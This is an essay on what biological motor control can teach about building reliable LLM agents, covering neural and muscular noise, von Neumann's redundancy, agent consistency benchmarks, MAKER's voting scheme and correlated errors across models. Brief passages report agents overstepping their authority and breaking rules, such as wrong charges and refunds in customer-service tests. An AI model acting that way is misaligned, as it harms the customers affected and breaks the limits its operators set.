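# Biological motor control as a model for reliable AI systems: what transfers and where the comparison breaks down

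## The comparison, and how nerves and learned models vary

Motor control is the process by which a nervous system directs muscles to produce movement, and the field that studies this process. A person can pick up a full cup thousands of times without spilling it, although no two of those movements are alike, the neurons behind them fire irregularly, and sensory signals about the hand's position arrive late. Engineers who build software around large language models (neural networks trained on text to predict what comes next) have a similar problem. They want the software to work every time, but the model at its centre gives different answers to the same request and is sometimes wrong. Some neuroscientists, roboticists and AI researchers think engineers can learn from the body's solutions.

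A neural network of this kind is a function approximator, a learned model that maps inputs to outputs by generalising from examples. Generalising lets it handle inputs that nobody listed in advance, but also makes it fallible, because a pattern found in the examples may not hold for the next case. When an ordinary program fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and remove it, but a network has no such line. Engineers are therefore in roughly the same position as the nervous system, which cannot swap its neurons for better ones and has to produce reliable behaviour from unreliable parts.

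The comparison is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that feedback governs both animals and machines. Around the same time W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the homeostat, an electrical device that changed its own connections at random until it reached a stable state. In the 1950s John von Neumann worked out how to compute reliably with unreliable components, and the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen turned control theory into a general engineering discipline in *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954). In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots from layers of simple controllers, a design called the subsumption architecture. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, see the influence of neuroscience in that design. They trace the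 idea of layers to the 1870s, when the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described the nervous system as a machine for sensing and moving that had evolved in three levels. In 2026 the comparison returned in a proposal for a cybernetics of AI and in a research programme in NeuroAI, the joint study of brains and artificial intelligence.

### What the motor system has to work with

*From Modules to Movement* (Salatiello, 2026) lists the conditions under which the brain controls movement, which include noisy and delayed feedback, slow actuators, and limited energy, with the whole brain running on about 20 watts. The noise begins in single cells. Ion channels in a neuron's membrane open and close at random, and a synapse (the junction between two neurons) releases varying amounts of transmitter. The same stimulus therefore produces a somewhat different train of impulses each time.

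Muscles add noise that grows with the force they produce. When someone tries to press on a sensor with a steady force, the force wavers, and it wavers about twice as much at twice the force. Researchers call this signal-dependent noise. The standard deviation of the force is σ = *ku*, where *u* is the size of the command and *k* is a constant for each finger. *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces* gives average values of *k* between 1.28% for the left index finger and 2.38% for the left little finger. With the right index finger's 1.62%, a push of 10 newtons would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 newtons, and a push of 40 newtons about 0.65.

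This small fact has large consequences for how to move. A fast movement needs strong commands, strong commands carry more noise, and so haste costs accuracy. Wolpert Lab's *Motor planning* uses the picture of darts scattering around a bullseye, and describes the theory that Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert built on this noise in 1998. An arm can take infinitely many routes to a target, yet people tend to choose the same smooth ones. On the theory, they choose the route that leaves the least scatter at the end. A jerky route needs bursts of strong command, which are exactly the noisy ones, so smoothness falls out as a by-product of aiming for precision. (If the noise were the same size whatever the command, the best policy would be to move as fast as possible and give errors less time to build up. People don't do that.)

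Measurements show that scatter grows with force, but the cause is disputed. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021), in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, simulated a shin muscle with 200 motor units, each made up of one motor neuron and the muscle fibres it drives. Earlier models had attributed the variability to irregular firing and to the separate twitches that each impulse causes. But at high firing rates the twitches fuse into a smooth pull, so this noise should not keep growing with force. When the simulation included this fusion, along with the mechanics of muscle contraction and a stretchy tendon, motor noise accounted for less than half of the variability seen in experiments and did not explain its growth with force. Nagamori and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the control loops themselves, and point out that visual feedback can change how much a person's force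 varies.

There is also evidence that variation arises further upstream, in planning. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* combined a detailed model of the body with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for large and small targets. The recordings were consistent with a contribution from planning. If execution noise alone explained why small targets require slow movements, variability in planning activity should not differ between target sizes. Neither result rules out signal-dependent noise, and this one explicitly gives it a role. The source of the noise matters to anyone borrowing from the motor system because it determines the remedy. A controller can only plan around noise that arises in the muscle, but improving the controller might reduce noise that arises in the controller itself.

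Sensory feedback is also delayed. Signals about what the hand is doing have to travel along nerves and through several stages of processing, so the brain always acts on slightly outdated information. The body has more muscles and joints than any one movement needs, and the nervous system has to choose among the possible combinations. Commands that once worked may also become wrong as the body changes, such as when children grow, muscles tire or people pick up heavy bags.

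Some of this variation is harmless. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) asked how much the parts of a biological system can vary while the system still performs close to its best. In one calculation, they placed 1,141 light receptors either on a regular lattice or at random and compared how much information each arrangement conveys about a natural scene. The lattice conveyed only slightly more at every noise level they tried. A human retina can therefore be disordered, and disordered differently in each person, with almost no loss of information. The same disorder would do much more harm in an insect's compound eye, where each receptor has its own lens and uneven spacing would push the lenses away from their best size. Whether variation in the parts affects the outcome depends on the system, so one has to work it out case by case.

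### An AI agent, and the ways it varies

An agent is an AI model run in a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools, checks the outputs and controls when to retry or stop. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness and recommends testing the two together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws the agent as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting, as a textbook would draw an animal. It sorts the agent's failures into four levels: a component gives a wrong output, the loop goes wrong although each output looks plausible, the agent oversteps its authority, or a network of agents and its oversight break down. An agent that retries forever because of an outdated note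 in its memory fails at the loop level, and testing the model alone would not reveal that fault.

The most familiar source of variation is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the chosen token added. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so two runs should in principle match, but in practice they often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how busy the server is. A difference in the last decimal place can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and everything after that token may then differ.

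Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much results vary between runs on a single task. They gave agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times without deliberately changing anything. For the median pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. A team that compared two pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one first between 28% and 44% of the time.

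Models' outputs also depend on wording, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rewrote each task's instructions in five equivalent ways and found that many models did worse on the rewrites. The same models handled tool failures and changes in data format well. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and that one small model chose option D too rarely, whichever answer was there.

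A third kind of variation comes from the world. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. The flight experiment gives a clear example. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. Part of what the programs had captured was specific to one year, so the improvement shrank even though the programs had developed no fault.

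Errors that do not vary matter most for the comparison with the body. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that language models had answered falsely with high confidence and sampled ten new answers to each. The models kept repeating the false answers. This defeats a popular safeguard, which is to ask a question several times and distrust the model when its answers disagree. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong on models without the later training that turns them into assistants, and 0.51 on the finished assistants.

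In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA cases for every experimenter who ran it, across different prompts. The true figure for persistent misconceptions is probably lower, because a few of those questions appear to have been ambiguous or mislabelled and some of the agreement came from the position of the options. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that letting a model reason at length before it answers makes its errors more consistent. Different models can also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were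 wrong.

### Scatter and systematic error

Some of these observations concern bias, the offset of the average answer from the right one, and others concern variance, the spread of answers around their average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. System A's answers average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while System B's average 110 with a standard deviation of 2. If we average *n* independent answers from one system, the mean squared error is offset² + (standard deviation)²/*n*, and its square root gives a typical error.

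| | Answers centre on | Spread | Typical error of one answer | Typical error of an average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| System B | 110 | 2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

Systems A and B perform equally badly on single answers. Combining twenty-five answers removes nearly all of System A's error, which is random scatter, but none of System B's, which is systematic error, or bias. System B also looks better to anyone who does not know the right answer, because its answers agree with each other.

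A healthy arm on a familiar task is mostly like System A, in that its movements scatter around roughly the right place. Glasses that shift the view sideways can make it like System B, so that every throw misses on the same side until the brain recalibrates. Language models have both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the task. The comparison therefore needs care, because the remedies the body uses against scatter will not correct an error that a model makes every time.

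For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, repeated attempts show how much of its error is scatter and how much is systematic. If an agent passes 70% of attempts and its failures are pure scatter, it has a 0.7 probability of passing each task on any attempt, and it passes all five attempts on 17% of tasks. If its failures are purely systematic, it passes 70% of tasks every time and never passes the rest. Real agents lie in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on customer-service tasks. The model succeeded on 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 25% of tasks, which is between the roughly 2% expected from pure scatter and the 61% expected from purely systematic error.

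Much stronger models show the same mixture. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 programming tasks, and in October 2026 they ran seven models five times on each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks completely at least once, but only 9 on all five runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 on all five. If Opus's successes had been spread evenly over all the tasks, it would have solved about 79 at least once and almost none on all five runs. The tasks were chosen to be hard for current models, so the figures exaggerate how erratic these systems would be on routine work. Which model is better depends on the user. As Vrdoljak and colleagues remark, someone who can check several attempts and keep the best gains more from Opus, while someone who gets a single attempt gains more from Astra.

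Average scores hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on single tasks in that experiment, but its overall score was the most stable from one round of runs to the next, because its ups and downs cancelled out across a hundred tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly broke down the variation in a Claude Sonnet model's recorded scores on 87 tasks, and found that close to a quarter of it came from which run the testers happened to save. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, and passed 12 of those every time.

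### How errors add up over a long task

Agents work in many steps, so small risks add up. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole task has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance that every step so far has succeeded drops below 50% at step 69. Raising each step's success rate to 99.9% brings the whole task's to about 90%, and reaching 99% for the whole task requires roughly 99.99% per step.

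This arithmetic is a standard argument for pessimism about long tasks, but each of its assumptions can fail, including the assumption that failures are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that one cannot simply multiply their reliabilities. Multiplying underestimates reliability in a chain where every step must succeed, because clustered failures spoil fewer runs. If the 1% of bad steps all fell in the same runs, 99% of runs would succeed. With backups, where one success is enough, multiplying overestimates reliability, because the backup tends to fail when the main system does.

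The assumption that every slip is fatal matters more. An agent that notices and repairs nine slips in ten has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, so it finishes about 90% of the time. The 37% figure is best read as the rate for an agent that repairs none. Repairing slips along the way is much closer to how a person reaches for a cup, with the arm going slightly off course and correcting throughout the movement. Vrdoljak and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a coding agent's risk of failure does not simply accumulate with each step. The median run took between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model, and within each model the number of steps had almost no relation to the score, with correlations between −0.15 and +0.17. If every step carried its own unrepairable risk, longer runs should have done visibly worse. The evidence is weak, because many steps in a long run are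 themselves checks and repairs, and the experimenters excluded and repeated runs that hit the step limit.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Success rates leave out most of what people mean by "dependable". Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University identified four dimensions of reliability, none drawn from biology, by studying how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control define the term.

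Consistency means that the agent does the same thing when it runs again under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues' main measure takes the success rate *p* on each task, computes (2*p* − 1)², and averages over tasks. A task that the agent passes all five times scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. A task it fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure is designed to isolate scatter, so an agent that fails every task every time counts as perfectly consistent. They also compare the paths that an agent takes to its results. In human reaching, though, variation in the path need not be a fault, since a person's reaches differ in their details and the cup still gets picked up. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave path consistency out for open-ended creative work.

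Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, measured as the success rate under faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions divided by the normal success rate. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it assigns more confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

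Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly as one minus risk, where risk is the probability of breaking a rule times the average severity when that happens. They deliberately leave safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that an earlier check had cleared of errors. Each agent ran each task five times. Overall reliability rose only a little over those 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action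 from run to run but in a different order. Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Agents broke rules less often, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

An agent that gets everything right is automatically consistent, but short of that point, accuracy and consistency did not rise together in these tests. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways of going about a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and it used another language model to judge safety violations. Newer models have also overtaken the ones it tested. But the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is just as clear in Vrdoljak and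 colleagues' results for the models of autumn 2026.

### What "transfer" can mean

People who say neuroscience can help here may be making claims of very different strength, and switching between those claims causes much confusion.

The strongest claim is that engineers should copy a neural circuit because its wiring produces the useful behaviour. For this to succeed, the copied feature has to be useful in itself and stay useful in silicon, and engineers can't safely assume either. For example, the brain's division into specialised modules might be a good design for a changing world. But Salatiello also reviews the idea that modules are a by-product of the way genes duplicate and then drift apart, in which case natural selection may never have favoured modularity for its own sake. Other features may solve problems that computers do not have, such as slow nerves or a 20-watt limit on power.

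A more modest claim is that the same mathematics describes both systems. The calculation behind the table above applies to neurons, thermometers and language models alike, as long as their errors are independent. Merel and colleagues give a richer example. Optimal feedback control, the leading theory of voluntary movement, assumes that the brain acts to minimise a cost function (error plus effort, for instance) and uses feedback to correct only what matters for the task. The theory is closely related to reinforcement learning, the method by which engineers train agents through reward. Shared mathematics is useful only if its assumptions hold in the new setting. For example, the formula for averaging independent errors does not apply to several models whose errors are not independent, even if it works for muscles.

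Most often, though, the claim is a loose lesson, such as having spare parts, correcting as you go, or letting quick, simple controllers handle what they can. Such a lesson can be a good reason to run an experiment, but it gives no evidence about the result, because failed designs can fit it as well as successful ones. Merel and colleagues describe how AI researchers trying to control simulated bodies kept arriving at layered designs, and so returned to themes that neuroscientists had emphasised in earlier decades. This could be a sign that layering is a sound principle, since two very different searches found it, or equally a sign that the engineers did not need the brain to find it.

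## Repetition and voting

An obvious remedy for an unreliable part is to use several copies and combine their outputs. The brain has many neurons that respond to the same thing, and engineers often ask a language model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Whether this helps depends mostly on whether the copies fail together. The basic mathematics was developed more than seventy years ago with neurons in mind.

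### Von Neumann's bundles

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), von Neumann asked whether a network of faulty components can compute reliably however large it grows. He regarded error as "an essential part of the process", as important to the design as the logic. His "organisms" are networks of logic gates, each of which takes a few on-or-off signals and outputs one. Each gate gives the wrong output with a small probability *ε*, independently of the others.

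Without protection, even a tiny error probability *ε* eventually makes the network's output useless. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics*, show this with a memory cell, a gate that stores one bit by feeding its output back into its own input. At each clock tick the bit flips with probability *ε*, so after *s* ticks the cell still holds the right bit with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)^*s*. If *ε* is 0.005, that probability is 68% after 100 ticks and 50.3% after 500, barely better than chance.

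If a calculation is run several times and the result is decided by majority vote, unreliable gates also have to take the vote, as Shannon explained in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*. Checking that vote would require another vote, and so on, which Shannon compared to asking who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann's first solution was to build each part of the network in triplicate, with devices to compare the copies. This works in theory, but it cannot reduce the error below a level that depends on the components, and Shannon reports that the number of components grows exponentially with the size of the original network.

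Von Neumann's better solution, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires. The bundle counts as "on" if, say, at least 90% of its wires are on, "off" if at most 10% are, and indeterminate otherwise. Multiplexing also replaces each gate with *N* copies, each of which takes one wire from every incoming bundle. One broken copy then spoils only one wire in the outgoing bundle, and the bundle still carries the same signal.

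The share of wrong wires still grows from one operation to the next. Suppose two bundles both mean "on", 10% of the wires in each are wrong, and they feed a set of AND gates, which give "on" only if both inputs are on. Only 81% of the gates receive two correct wires, so 19% of the outgoing wires are wrong and the outgoing bundle is indeterminate.

A restoring stage therefore follows every operation. It splits and scrambles the wires and feeds them in threes to majority gates, which output the value carried by at least two of their three inputs. If a fraction *a* of the wires was on before, then about 3*a*² − 2*a*³ are on afterwards (*a*³ for the gates with three inputs on, plus 3*a*²(1 − *a*) for those with exactly two). This moves any *a* above one half towards 1 and any *a* below one half towards 0. In the example, one restoring stage cuts the wrong wires from 19% to 9.5%, and a second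 cuts them to 2.5%.

The majority gates fail too, so voting works only if their error rate is below a threshold. With gate error *ε*, the fraction of wires on after the stage becomes *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*a*² − 2*a*³). The stage pushes a bundle away from an even split only if the slope of this curve at *a* = ½ exceeds 1. The slope there is 1.5(1 − 2*ε*), so *ε* has to be below 1/6. If gates fail 20% of the time, each stage brings the bundle closer to half on and half off, and adding more wires won't help. If they fail 0.5% of the time, the bundle settles with about 0.5% of its wires wrong. The gates still make errors, but the errors no longer accumulate. Enough gates could still fail at once to change the bundle's meaning, but this becomes rapidly less likely as *N* grows.

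Achieving high reliability through voting takes an enormous number of redundant components. In an example that Shannon repeats, von Neumann started with majority gates that fail once in 200 operations. A redundancy of 60,000 to 1 reduced the failure rate to 10⁻²⁰, low enough for a machine as complex and fast as the brain to run for a hundred years with about one error.

Shannon concluded that something like this might possibly explain the brain's reliability. But Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the mathematical study of nerve networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his own findings, because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Another difficulty is the assumption that failures are independent. Scrambling the wires keeps errors that arose together from reaching the same majority gate again, but it does not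 protect against a cause that affects most of the gates at once.

### Averaging across neurons

Neuroscientists have studied in detail how the signals of many similar neurons can be pooled. This is a simpler use of redundancy than von Neumann's restoring stages, which nobody has found in the brain. If *N* neurons respond to the same stimulus and their noise is independent, the standard deviation of their average is √*N* times smaller than that of one neuron. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* estimates that pooling about 75 neurons in this way would match an animal's ability to tell the orientation of striped patterns. A mouse has about a million neurons in the primary visual cortex of each hemisphere, so under 0.1% of them would be enough.

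This makes it hard to see why animals are not far better at such tasks. In some early experiments, single neurons detected faint signals about as well as the entire visual system, according to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*. In 1994, Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome proposed an answer based on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Neighbouring neurons share a little of their noise, and even a little shared noise caps what pooling can achieve.

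To see why, think of each neuron's fluctuations as partly private and partly common to the whole group. Averaging cancels the private part but leaves the common part untouched. If every pair of neurons has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* times the variance of one neuron. The *N* neurons are therefore worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, and this number can never exceed 1/*r*. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical correlation between nearby neurons in sensory cortex. At *r* = 0.1, a hundred neurons are worth about 9 independent ones, a thousand are worth 9.9, and a million are still worth fewer than 10. That fits with an earlier suggestion by Shadlen and Newsome, which *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes, that the brain pools groups of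 about 100 similar neurons. Beyond that size there would be little left to gain.

The cap applies to plain averaging of similar neurons, but the brain may use a better method. If one group of neurons fires more when a stimulus appears and another group fires less, subtracting the second signal from the first cancels any noise that the two groups share. Neurons that prefer the same stimulus also differ in other ways, and *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding* (Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues, 2013) cites theoretical work in which this diversity lets a large population escape the cap. It is hard to establish how much the cap matters in a living brain because experimenters rarely have enough data on large groups of neurons recorded together.

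### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) present MAKER, a system for language models that closely resembles von Neumann's. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly. The leading models of the time, which other researchers had asked to write out whole solutions, usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

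MAKER starts by giving each move to a separate model call. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and ordinary software passes both to the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so a long record of moves cannot confuse the model.

MAKER then holds a vote on each move. It keeps sampling answers until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability *p*, and a single wrong answer comes up otherwise. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. The same ratio holds for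 every such pair of sequences and hence for the vote as a whole. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

For a model that is right 99% of the time on every move, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (*k*) | Odds of getting a move right | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run | Average answers per move |
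|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 0.011 | 99% | 4.1 |

Each additional vote of required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by 99, while MAKER has to sample only about one more answer per move. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead of five votes.

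Voting only works if it happens often enough. When a call makes several moves at once, two answers agree only if all of their moves agree, and long sequences rarely match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, making 100 moves per call would multiply the total cost by 2.7, and making 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000. Von Neumann put a restoring stage after every operation for much the same reason, to correct errors before they spread. MAKER needs three or four copies where he needed tens of thousands, largely because a conventional program counts its votes and practically never miscounts.

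The last part of MAKER discards suspicious responses, those that run past 750 tokens or have the wrong format, and samples replacements. Meyerson and colleagues found that responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Removing bad responses helped mainly because they clustered on particular moves. When a lenient program tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding the badly formatted answers instead reduced that number.

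The full run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model from 2025, with *k* = 3. That was enough because the model's error rate per move was closer to 0.1% than to 1%, and at 0.1% the formula puts the chance of a perfect run at 99.9%. MAKER settled almost every move within a few rounds of voting, but one move took 18 rounds.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to other work, because most office work or programming does not divide into a million nearly identical steps whose answers a program can compare for an exact match. The prompt supplied a strategy, so the model only had to carry out a solution, and the researchers knew beforehand how to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, which they chose as a test of execution. They have made a preliminary version in which agents also vote on how to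 split up a problem, and report promising results on multiplying long numbers.

Most importantly, voting requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single rival has 0.6, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it less than 2% of the time. More votes make the system wrong more often on such a step because voting favors the most likely answer.

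The average error rate doesn't show whether the condition holds. A model that is wrong 1% of the time on every move has the same 99% accuracy as one that is always wrong on 1% of the moves and always right on the rest. Voting with *k* = 4 gives the first model a 99% chance of a perfect run, but the second will fail at any *k*. Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and found none that was wrong both times. This is decent evidence that consistent errors were rare, though in a task this long a single one would have made the run fail.

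### When the voters share their errors

The formula for correlated neurons also applies to votes. Repeated answers from one model are correlated whenever some questions are harder for the model than others. For the model that is always wrong on the same 1% of moves, the correlation is 1, and a thousand votes are no more reliable than one. Taking votes from different models should help if the models make mistakes on different questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine model judges and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By the formula, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

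*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are tempting and might mislead people too, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models were copies of one another, but it affects a vote the same way whatever its cause. More accurate models tended to make similar errors even across different companies and architectures, so buying the best model from each of several companies does not ensure independent votes.

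*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which firms made decisions separately rather than as a panel. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The researchers conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. Correlated errors did lower the vote's accuracy, since 15 models with the same accuracies and independent errors would have reached about 98%. But the average model scored only about 75%, nearly ten points below the vote. The vote was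 less accurate than the best model partly because weaker models had equal votes. Someone who doesn't know which model is best could still reasonably take a vote.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers infer that the collective "knows" the answer but that no vote can bring it out. I would not put much weight on this number, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 independent guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

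Chen's free-response test below points the same way.

Pairwise correlations also leave out something important. Suppose that two trios of models, each with members A, B and C, answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong models in trio 1 | Wrong models in trio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

In both trios, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the error rates and pairwise correlations are identical. Yet a majority vote gets three questions right in trio 1 and only one in trio 2. The number of effective votes is therefore a useful guide to how much redundancy a panel has, but it does not determine how accurate the panel's majority vote will be.

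Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured what the pairwise figures miss. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. With only 17 such problems the true rate could lie anywhere between 3% and 8%, but whatever it is, it sets a ceiling. A method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, cannot be right when all the answers are wrong. (A method that composes a new answer could in principle get past the ceiling.)

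The format of the questions mattered a great deal. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, at least one of the 52 models tested chose the right answer, since with four options and dozens of models, at least one usually guesses correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had the models answer in their own words, there were 10 that every model got wrong.

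Gains were hard to get even below the ceiling. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that, on average, the majority vote did worse than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard benchmark and by 2 on an easier mix. This happened because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Software built to predict which model would answer a question correctly captured almost none of the possible improvement. When Chen used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, with a description of each model's strengths, it chose the same model every time.

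### Choosing models that differ

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if models' errors were independent, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models. They also show that when models find the same questions difficult, the error rate cannot fall below a certain minimum, however many models one adds. In their calculation, a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and part of that score is common to all models. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an infinite panel is wrong on about 12% of questions. Lowering the correlation lowers this minimum, which is the reason to choose models that differ.

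Combining answers from different models has produced small measured gains over repeating one model. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 in the mixed group and 0.80 in the repeated one, so by the formula the three answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes in the mixed group and 1.2 in the repeated one. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. On mathematics problems the advantage was 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

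Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick a varied group of models without knowing which questions each one gets wrong. They had 38 models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and used a standard compression algorithm to measure how similar the responses were, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. They corrected for length and the mix of characters by repeating the calculation on scrambled text. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

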